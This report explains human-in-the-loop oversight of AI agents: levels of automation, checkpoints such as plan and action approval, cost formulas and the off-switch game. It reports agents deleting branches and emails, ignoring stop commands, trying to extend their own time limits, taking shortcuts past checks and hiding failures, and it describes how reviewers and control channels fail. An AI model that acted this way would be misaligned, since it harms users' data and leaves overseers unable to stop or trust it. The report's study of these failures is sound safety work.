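# Human-in-the-loop oversight and fully automated control of systems that pursue declared goals

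## What is a human-in-the-loop system?

A human-in-the-loop system is an automated system that stops at some point in its work and waits for a person's approval before continuing. Engineers use this arrangement, and looser versions of it, where people give a machine a goal and leave it to find and carry out the steps. Examples include aircraft, chemical plants, weapons, driverless cars and AI agents that write software or tidy up a company's files. Fully automated control is the opposite extreme, in which the machine acts and nobody is in a position to step in first. Much of the argument about safe automation is over where between these extremes a given task belongs.

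Definitions of automation vary slightly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (2003), in *Automation*, a chapter of its design standard, defines it as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. A textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), also titled *Automation*, uses a wider definition that includes work a person could conceivably do. The wider definition fits AI agents better, since some of what they do, such as reading every file on a server in an afternoon, is work that people never did.

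### The feedback loop

The loop in "human-in-the-loop" is a feedback loop, and a room thermostat is one of the simplest examples. Someone sets the dial to 20 °C. That target is the declared goal, meaning the objective a person states to a system. The thermostat senses the room temperature T, which is 17 °C on a cold morning. It compares the reading with the target, e = 20 − T, and gets 3 degrees. It then decides by a fixed rule. The heater goes on if e is above 0.5, goes off if e is below −0.5, and otherwise stays as it is. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the heater from constantly switching on and off around 20 °C. Finally, the thermostat acts by closing or opening a switch. The room warms, the next reading is higher, and the cycle starts again.

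An AI agent runs the same cycle, but its parts are less clearly defined. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents as systems that typically use large language models to carry out multiple steps without a person programming each one. Suppose an office manager asks such an agent in writing to free up 200 gigabytes on the shared server by Friday. The agent senses by listing the folders and their sizes. It compares the free space with the 200 gigabytes. It decides on a next step, such as compressing old logs or deleting a folder, and acts by running the command. The server's output shows how much space has been freed, and the language model reads it on its next pass.

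The thermostat follows a rule that its designer fixed in advance and can take only two actions, whereas the agent's model works out each step as it goes and can do anything that its access to the server permits.

### What a declared goal leaves out

The manager's instruction doesn't mention that one research dataset exists nowhere else, that the backups are not clutter, or that a colleague on leave will want her drafts when she returns. The manager would never think to write these things down, because any employee would know them or ask. But an agent that deleted the dataset to free 200 gigabytes on the server by Friday would meet the declared goal exactly.

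A thermostat's dial omits just as much. Its setting doesn't account for the fuel bill, and the heater will run all night if someone leaves a window open. But the worst a thermostat can do is leave a heater on or off. Omitted conditions matter more when a system has more ways to pursue its goal, and this breadth is the main appeal of agents. Mitchell and colleagues write that a core benefit of agents is that people need to specify less, but that the same flexibility raises the risk of consequential actions nobody foresaw, such as silently editing or deleting files, making unauthorised payments, or exposing private data.

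A longer instruction would help, but the manager can list only the conditions that occur to her. Testing before release has a similar limit. Developers build agents to handle many different uses, so, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, and thorough tests of multi-step behaviour take far more resources than tests of single answers. The manager can still inspect the result, but here it is a number that is the same whether the agent removed junk or the only copy of the dataset. Agents also sometimes produce reports that conceal failures.

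This is why someone may need to check the means as well as the result, and to do so while the work is under way, since discovering a deletion afterwards does not reverse it. Mitchell and colleagues reach that conclusion in a position paper, drawing on other people's studies to argue that reviewing outputs misses errors. They do not claim that a person who watches the steps will reliably spot the bad one, and much of their paper is about why that person may miss it.

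### Three modes and two tests

People use "human in the loop" for almost any human involvement. Mitchell and colleagues' definition covers providing feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data. It reflects usage fairly, but it groups a person who must press a button before anything happens with a person who rates the outcome a week later. Two tests distinguish such cases: what happens if the person does not respond, and whether the person has time to act before the action takes effect.

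A human-in-the-loop system acts only after a person approves. A human-on-the-loop system acts by default while a person watches and can stop it. A fully automated system also acts by default, but no person is able or expected to intervene before the action takes effect.

All three are possible on the office server. In the first, the agent lists the folders it plans to delete and waits for approval. If the manager goes home ill, the disk is still full on Friday and the dataset is still intact. In the second, the agent posts its list at noon and starts deleting at five o'clock unless someone objects. If the manager is ill, the agent deletes the folders. If she is at her desk, she has five hours to notice the dataset on the list and stop the run. In the third, the agent deletes each folder as soon as it selects it and records the deletion in a log. The manager can read each entry only after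 the deletion, though the log may help her restore something from a backup or write a better instruction next time.

The time test is the one designers can fail without noticing. If the five hours are cut to two seconds, the screen still shows a stop button and silence still counts as consent, but the manager has no more control than she had with the log. Her control depends on the time budget, which is the time between when someone could first notice a problem and the last moment when action still helps. Whether it is long enough also depends on how quickly the person can read the list, understand it and reach the button. A five-hour window on a Sunday with nobody on duty amounts to fully automated control, because nobody is expected to look.

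Waiting for approval can also do harm. The server stays much as it is while the agent waits for an answer, but an aircraft descending towards a hillside will hit it if the collision-avoidance system needs the pilot's approval to pull up and the pilot doesn't respond. So the silence test identifies the mode, but it can't show which mode is safer, because that depends on whether acting or failing to act does more damage.

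The two human modes also put the person in different loops. In the first mode, she is part of the machine's feedback loop, and the machine cannot act on a decision without her. In the second, the machine completes that loop by itself, and she runs a slower one around it, comparing what the machine is doing with what she wanted and intervening when they differ. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called the second arrangement supervisory control: people program a computer from time to time and receive information from it continually, while the computer controls the process directly. Such jobs were common by 1983. The US National Research Council (1983) reported in *Supervisory Control Systems* that automation had created more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", a combination that can weaken the skills the job requires.

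### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan's interest in combining human and automatic control came partly from undersea work. In the 1970s human divers were reaching their depth limits, remotely operated arms were clumsy, murky water and signal delays made direct control difficult, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could manage alone. A practical solution was to give the arm a small feedback loop of its own and keep a person in charge of the larger task. One such system, under development at MIT, could take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled, repeating this until the force sensor read below a set threshold, which meant the nut was free. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button. Because the feedback loop ran entirely at the arm, a slow link to the surface delayed the operator's next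 order but didn't disrupt the movement already in progress.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control such equipment at different degrees of automation and introduced a ten-level scale that engineers still use. The scale's wording has changed over the years. The table below condenses the version that Hornbæk and colleagues print, which follows a restatement in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The last column adds the silence test.

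| Level | What the computer does | If the person stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision | No action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out the action if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a set time for a veto, then acts | Action when the time runs out |
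| 7 | Acts, and informs the person | Action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | Action |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Action |

Level 1 still involves a machine. The human does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine", according to PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers.

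The line between human-in-the-loop and everything above it falls between levels 5 and 6. The manager's list that waits for approval is at level 5, and the list with a five o'clock deadline is at level 6, where the system acts unless someone stops it. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system tells the person. The scale doesn't include the time test, except as a veto period of unspecified length at level 6. A level 7 system that reports as it starts a two-hour job is human-on-the-loop, because a person watching has plenty of time to stop it, but a level 7 system that reports a completed bank transfer is fully automated.

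A single ladder also implies a trade-off between automation and human control that need not exist. A thermostat switches the heating on and off automatically, and the householder can control the temperature more precisely than with a hand-fed stove. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

### Four functions, each with its own level

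In the same year, Parasuraman and colleagues offered a refinement that split a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. These functions follow a simple model of a human operator, who senses, interprets, chooses, and responds. They also resemble the thermostat's cycle, where comparison is a small part of analysis. Designers can then choose a level of automation for each function separately.

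Hornbæk and colleagues give examples of each. Simple acquisition automation uses a motor to turn a radar sensor towards a detected target, while more advanced forms sort incoming information by priority. Analysis automation includes projecting a trend in a factory's output from past sensor data. Decision automation covers planning a route around bad weather or supporting a medical diagnosis. Action automation carries out a choice, in part or in full.

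Two systems that keep aircraft from flying into the ground show how the level of automation can vary between functions. Both can sense where the aircraft is and work out where its path leads without the pilot's help. One then recommends a manoeuvre that the pilot can ignore, which Hornbæk and colleagues rate at level 4 for decision-making. The other can take control if the pilot fails to respond, and they rate it from level 5 to level 8, depending on how long the pilot has and when the system informs the pilot. The two can be equally automated in acquisition and analysis, so a single number for the whole aircraft would hide the difference in decision-making, which is the one that matters to the pilot.

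There are good reasons to automate some functions further than others. Decisions require assumptions about how good or bad the possible outcomes would be, which analysis can often do without. A machine can measure a folder's size and find when someone last opened it, but the manager may well want to keep the job of judging whether anyone will miss it. Under the framework, designers first consider how a given degree of automation would affect the performance of the people involved, then how reliable the machine is and what harm its mistakes could do. The answers can differ between functions of the same machine. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, so the person's remaining work is seldom just the old job with fewer tasks.

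The functions depend on one another. Suppose the agent gathers the file data, analyses it and proposes deletions, while the manager makes the decision. If the list shows her only each folder's size and the date of its last use, the irreplaceable dataset will look disposable, and she will approve its deletion in good faith. Although she has full authority over the decision, the agent has determined what she can know about it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore call a human in the loop a meaningful solution only "if the human can independently see into the loop".

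### Three origins of the phrase

Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three separate lineages, and confusion between them is common.

In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm. A pilot supervises automatic systems, notices when something is going wrong and takes over. The concern is whether, under pressure, the pilot understands the situation and can still fly the aircraft.

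In weapons systems, the person is there to authorise force. Bonnie Docherty, in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, sorted weapons by whether a human must initiate the attack, may abort it, or has no part in it, and called the three cases in, on and out of the loop. The silence test matters morally as well as practically here, because it determines whether a weapon can kill without anyone having decided that it should. Laws and military policies have since added their own definitions.

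In machine learning, the human in the loop teaches the model. People label examples or correct the model's outputs, often focusing on the cases that will improve it most, and developers train the model on the results. A radiologist who marks tumours on scans for this purpose is in the loop in this sense. The finished model might then sort patients without human oversight, so the same product can be human-in-the-loop to the engineers who trained it and fully automated to the hospital that runs it.

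With AI agents, one user takes on the roles from all three lineages. The user has to authorise steps and catch harmful ones, and their clicks may also be used to train the next model. This report covers the first two uses, preventing harm and authorising action, and their extension to AI agents.

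## Where can the human check sit?

People can check an agent's work at six points. They can set its goal and permissions, approve its plan, approve single actions, watch it live and stop it if needed, decide the cases it refers to them, or audit the record afterwards. Early checks have the best chance of preventing harm, but they require people to judge actions the agent hasn't taken yet. Later, people can see what the agent did but may be unable to undo it.

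An incident at Anthropic illustrates the differences. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 engineering post that draws on Anthropic's internal log of agent errors, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work within a software project, and programmers keep local ones on their own machines and remote ones on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, built a search pattern to select some, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

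### Setting the goal and permissions

At this position the user sees only their own instruction and a page of settings. There is no action to inspect, so they can guard only against errors they foresee. In the branch case, the user could have written "delete the local branches I've finished with, and leave the server alone", or run the agent under an account with no right to delete anything on the server. Either step could have prevented the deletion, but the second is more dependable. A language model has to interpret the instruction correctly and keep following it throughout a long job, whereas the server blocks the deletion even if the model misreads or loses track of the instruction.

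A limit that the agent can change is no more binding than a written instruction. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe tests of a system the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate scientific research. The testers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments overran, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making them run faster.

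People vary in how much care they take over this stage. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another used the default mode and had barely looked at the configuration. Several felt they had little control over what an agent did once it was running. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the study sought out heavy users, so less experienced people may well take less care.

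Settings also determine which of the later checks take place. Claude Code traditionally asked before running a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports how often users had switched that off. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were broad enough to have much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off altogether. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability. In practice, users also make a large part of that decision, sometimes just to get rid of an annoying prompt.

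### Plan approval

In plan approval, a person accepts or rejects the system's plan before any work starts. In the branch case, the user would notice the misunderstanding if the plan read "list the branches on the server, select the old ones, delete them", and could correct it before anything was lost. But a plan to "identify stale branches and remove them" would be as ambiguous as the request, and the user would probably approve it.

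Plan approval is best at catching misread goals and poor approaches. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked hard at it, going through several drafts with the agent and breaking large tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. One sometimes wrote the core of the code by hand when the agent kept missing the point. Another had learned from working with an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a conflicting one elsewhere.

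An agent may not follow an approved plan, and some problems appear only when it starts working on the real files. Yet several of these developers treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and checked the plan instead of the work. "I just look at the plan," one told the researchers. This saves a lot of reading, but mistakes the agent makes while carrying out the plan can go unnoticed.

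Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, according to Anthropic's August figures. The company infers that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible, but a rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one. Someone who refines a plan over four rounds may reject three drafts, and someone else may turn down a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

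### Action approval

In action approval, a person accepts or rejects a single step before the agent carries it out. The user in the branch case would see the delete command, including the server's name. A programmer who read it carefully would have a good chance of catching the error, and rejecting the command would prevent all the harm.

The prompt may leave out what matters, as the office manager's list of folders did. The agent selected branches by a search pattern, so the command might show the pattern but not the branches it matched or the colleagues who were using them. In a similar case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name on a shared computing cluster. A prompt naming that job would help only a user who knew it belonged to someone else. Steps also vary greatly in how much they do, and approving one means approving all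 of it. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that one typed command can replace many clicks, which makes each mistake more consequential.

Approving actions is also tiring. Anthropic describes users making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. This probably leads to approval fatigue, where users check requests less carefully as more of them accumulate. A 97% acceptance rate is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, since most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

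The rejection rate alone doesn't show how well users review requests. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. If users reject exactly those 30, the rejection rate is 3% and their review is perfect. If they reject 30 sound requests and approve all the harmful ones, the rate is still 3%, but they have made 30 false rejections (sound actions blocked) and 30 missed errors (harmful actions let through). The change in the rate over time is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported 93% acceptance in an earlier engineering post, so rejections fell from 7% to 3%, but users may have become careless, or the requests may have become safer. To tell which happened, we would need to know which requests were harmful, as researchers did in an experiment with 1,053 testers described later.

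### Live monitoring with a stop command

A person can monitor the agent live, usually through a scrolling log or a view of its browser, and halt the run. Watching the steps in sequence can reveal errors that no single step would show, such as an agent repeating actions without making progress. However, the agent has usually begun a harmful step by the time it appears on the screen, so halting the run tends to limit the damage rather than prevent it.

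How much damage a user can prevent by interrupting an agent depends on how fast the user reacts and how fast the agent acts. Suppose 60 remote branches match the agent's pattern and it deletes one every two seconds. The user takes 20 seconds to notice, 15 to understand what is happening and 5 to stop it. In those 40 seconds, the agent deletes 20 branches, leaving 40 intact. If the agent deletes all 60 with one command, the job may be over before anyone can react.

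The stop command also needs a channel that works when the agent misbehaves. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent running on her Mac mini, and told it to confirm before acting. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox overfilled the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The agent compressed its earlier conversation to make room and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, lost her instruction. It started deleting emails. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone. She had to run to the computer and kill all the processes.

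These accounts rest on Yue's own posts, and they differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails, despite repeated commands to stop. Whatever the reason those commands failed, a stop message typed into a conversation is just more text for the model to interpret. Killing the process works even if the model has lost all its context, but someone has to be able to reach the machine. The instruction to confirm first was also only text in the conversation, so the approval step disappeared without warning.

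The best data on how people use stop commands come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions and compared Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. This is typically about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand had grown to over 45 minutes by January.

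Anthropic interprets the two increases as a shift from approving every step to watching for moments when human intervention is needed. It therefore advises regulators against requiring approval of every action. Anthropic sells the product and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its argument still deserves attention because a person who intervenes at the right moment may prevent more harm than one who routinely approves every action.

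We can't tell from the interruption rate whether users interrupt at the right moment. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic's list of five common reasons doesn't include stopping a harmful action, although some corrections may have stopped one. The researchers acknowledge that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the sample.

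A person who interrupts an agent may not have been watching it continuously. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never went looking through an agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble from rough cues, such as a run that took unusually long. They mostly gave agents small tasks, so they may have had little reason to watch. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

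### Escalation of selected cases

With escalation, the system selects which cases to pass to a person and handles the rest itself. The person sees far fewer requests than under action approval and can give each one more attention. They can still prevent harm if the system waits for an answer, but they never see errors in the cases it doesn't escalate.

The simplest way to select cases is a fixed rule, such as asking before every deletion on a shared server. That would have caught the branch deletion, but it would also prompt the user for every harmless one. Agents can also ask when a request is unclear. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about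 a vague request, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that these figures don't establish that it asked at the right times. An agent won't ask what "old branches" means if the model doesn't detect that the phrase is ambiguous.

Another option is an automated reviewer, a separate program that allows or blocks the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, but a second model checks riskier steps, including most shell commands, before they run. Anthropic says this reviewer would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. The agent then receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands over to the user. If it has no way to ask the user, it shuts down rather than continue without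 approval. A later section covers how often such reviewers are right.

A well-placed question from an agent can alert a person to an assumption they might otherwise miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, on three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

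### Audit afterwards

An auditor sees the finished result and whatever record the agent left. In the branch case, the log would list the deletions. Colleagues who still had copies could restore their branches, but work that existed only on the server might be lost for good. As on the office server, the log comes too late to prevent the harm, but the user can tighten the permissions before the next run. Where an action is easy to undo, an audit can replace approval. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits to project files without a check, partly because users can review the changes through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.

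Auditing can uncover errors that a correct-looking result hides. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose team tests agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare the speed of fruit flies with a small light on and with it off. The proper method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group, but one agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

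A person who checks the working can still miss some errors. Another task was to label, frame by frame, whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging forward. As a quick test, the lead researcher checked on a graph that the left and right legs of a walking fly alternated, since an early step has gone wrong if they don't. But one programming language the lab uses numbers frames from zero and another from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting will attach every label to the wrong frame, but the code will run without errors and the legs on the graph will still alternate. Passi and Singh's examples come from a single team, so they can't show how common such errors are, but they show that an auditor needs to know the method as well as the expected answer.

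The auditor also needs time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line of code the agent wrote for serious work. Others skimmed the code or relied on passing tests. Each time they asked the agent for a fix, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

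Better presentation helps with speed more than with accuracy. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

In a second study, the researchers built three summaries of an agent's work and asked 12 participants whether the agent's answers were correct. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers tested the designs on different questions, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the steps had looked reasonable.

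A third study, also of 12 people, tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. The researchers report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). A designer who measured only review time would have counted the new interface as a success, though with so few people these are only early estimates.

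### How commercial agents combine the checks

Most agents in use seem to have some check. In its February study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents built on its models and had Claude classify them. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions had human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, where approving each step becomes less practical. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

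Products usually ask for confirmation only before actions with serious consequences. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence" and that users could interrupt it or take over the browser at any time. Passi and Singh, who quote the announcement, object that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Magentic-UI also asks before irreversible steps, and it lets users edit the plan and take over the browser. Some of its users wanted to be able to suggest an alternative when it asked, instead of only answering yes or no.

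Asking for confirmation suits decisions that the user can settle with a single answer. For a long series of small steps on a sensitive website, a product can instead require the user to watch, pausing the agent whenever they leave its window. This ensures someone is present, though they may not be paying attention.

The system should refuse an action outright when a user's approval shouldn't be enough to authorise it. Anthropic designed the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. Users who want to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This stops a tired user from approving the action without thinking, but it also means that someone with a legitimate reason has to bypass the safeguard.

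The branch deletion falls between confirmation and refusal. Under auto mode's rules, "clean up my branches" is too vague to authorise deleting a batch of them, so the agent needs a more specific instruction first. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

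## When is a human check worth its cost?

A human check is worth having when the harm it prevents outweighs the good work it blocks, the reviewer's time and the delay. Designers can estimate each of these at least roughly and combine them in a short formula.

### A formula for one action

Suppose an agent proposes an action, such as deleting a batch of folders. The action causes a loss L with probability p and otherwise brings a benefit B. An action that isn't taken is worth zero. If the agent acts without review, the average result is (1 − p)·B − p·L.

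Now a person reviews the action first. She catches a harmful action with probability d, the detection rate, and blocks a sound one with probability f, the false rejection rate. The average result becomes (1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − d)·L, minus the reviewer's cost k and the cost of delay w. Subtracting the unreviewed result from the reviewed one cancels most of the terms, and review pays when

p·L·d − (1 − p)·B·f > k + w

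The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, minus the benefit that she blocks by mistake.

If p = 0.1, L = 60, B = 10 and f = 0.03, the action is worth 9 − 6 = 3 on average without review. The rate d = 0.136 comes from an experiment described in the next section. With these values, the reviewer prevents a loss of 0.1 × 60 × 0.136 = 0.816 and forgoes a benefit of 0.9 × 10 × 0.03 = 0.27, so the review is worth 0.546 before costs. A perfect reviewer, with d = 1 and f = 0, would be worth 6.

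If these units are pounds and the reviewer's time costs £60 an hour, 0.546 pays for about 33 seconds of reading and 6 pays for six minutes. Half a minute may be enough to check one command, but not a list of several hundred folders. A reviewer who reads for longer will probably catch more, so d tends to rise with k and the cheapest review is not always the best value.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful actions are. If only one action in a hundred is harmful, the same reviewer prevents a loss of 0.082 but forgoes a benefit of 0.297, so the check makes things worse even if she works for free. This matters for agents because many of their steps are routine.

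A reviewer also has to tell good actions from bad ones. A reviewer who blocks a tenth of all requests at random has d = f = 0.1, which prevents a loss of 0.6 and forgoes a benefit of 0.9. Random blocking helps only if the average action does more harm than good, and in that case nobody should run the agent. A reviewer who approves everything changes nothing and still costs k + w.

### Irreversible losses and late approvals

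The loss from an action depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. Suppose the loss of 60 applies only when folders are gone for good. If a backup works 95% of the time and restoring from it means a loss of 2, the average loss falls to 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 60 = 4.9. The reviewer with a 13.6% detection rate now prevents a loss of only 0.067 but still forgoes a benefit of 0.27, so the office would do better without her.

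The backup also helps far more than her review did. It raises the average value of an unreviewed deletion from 3 to 8.51, whereas her review of the irreversible deletion raised it to 3.546 at most. Where designers can make an action reversible, doing so is often a better use of money than a weak check. But a backup only helps if someone notices the loss while the backup still exists, and it can't reverse sending an email outside the organization or revealing a secret to strangers. Those actions keep their full L, which is the main reason to spend reviewers' time on them.

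An average can be a poor guide when a single loss would be ruinous. A bankrupt firm can't make the money back on later actions, so a firm facing that risk has reason to pay more for review than the formula implies.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate because it depends on how long the person takes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assigns two costs to asking a person a question, a fee for the answer and a cost for each period the agent spends waiting. The agent can also search for the answer itself. Suppose an answer costs 2, each hour of waiting costs 0.5 and a reply takes ten hours on average. A question then costs 7 on average. If each search costs 1, the agent should keep searching while the next search has more than a one in seven chance of success, and ask once repeated failures have pushed the chance below that. The agent should therefore search more when the person is slower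 to reply. When one reviewer serves many agents, the wait includes time in a queue, which a later section covers.

Past a certain point, delay makes a correct decision useless. If the agent finds at noon that the office server will fill up at one o'clock and stop the firm's database, a manager who approves the right deletion at two is too late to keep the database running. In the numerical example, a perfect reviewer who always answers too late prevents all the harm but also loses all the benefit, so the result is 0, compared with 3 for letting the agent act unreviewed.

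In the example, blocking an action is harmless, but that isn't true when an aircraft needs to pull up to avoid a hillside. The benefit B then has to include preventing the crash. If B is 1,000 instead of 10, a 3% false rejection rate loses 27 per action, far more than the 6 that perfect detection could save.

### The off-switch game

So far the designer has decided whether a person reviews the action. But a capable machine might be able to go ahead without asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model of a robot and a person to study whether such a machine would have any reason to wait.

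The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero. The robot's objective is to maximise the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her, but for the proposed action it has only a range of possible values and their probabilities.

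Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to 60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she says no, in which case the result is zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, 8 more than booking at once.

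The gain comes entirely from avoiding the bookings Alice would have hated. These have a 40% chance and an average loss of 20, so avoiding them is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8. This is p·L from the cost formula, with a perfect reviewer whose time is free. A rational person vetoes only what would hurt her, so a robot that shares her interests can never expect to lose by asking. It expects to gain whenever it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

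The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it is zero when the robot has no doubt. If the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking gains only 0.5.

Human error also reduces the gain from asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who is more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. The person allows an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means more erratic choices. The folder deletion is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1. Asking a perfectly rational person about it gains 6. The gain falls to about 3.6 at β = 10 and about 0.3 at β = 60. At β = 100, the robot's expected utility is higher if it doesn't ask.

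For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking has an exact form:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] measures how strongly her approval responds to the action's real value. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Asking is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and her answers are informative. When she answers more or less at random, the robot only loses some of its good actions. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear idea of what to do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

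Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this problem, because a robot with no idea what the person wants can't choose a sensible action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to ask but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

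### Objections to the game

The result depends on several assumptions. The game has one round, the robot and the person get the same payoff, and she knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Asking her does not reduce that payoff. The robot starts with sound beliefs, maximises expected utility, and can learn her preferences only from her decision.

The main published objection is that the person's answer may be unreliable, because people mishear, change their minds, lie and deceive themselves. A confident machine will defer only to a person who is almost always right. Neth supposes that Alice's answer is wrong with some small probability ε, whichever way she feels about the hotel. For the confident Rob, asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and beyond that he books without asking. For the unsure Rob, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so he keeps asking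 until Alice is wrong about 31% of the time.

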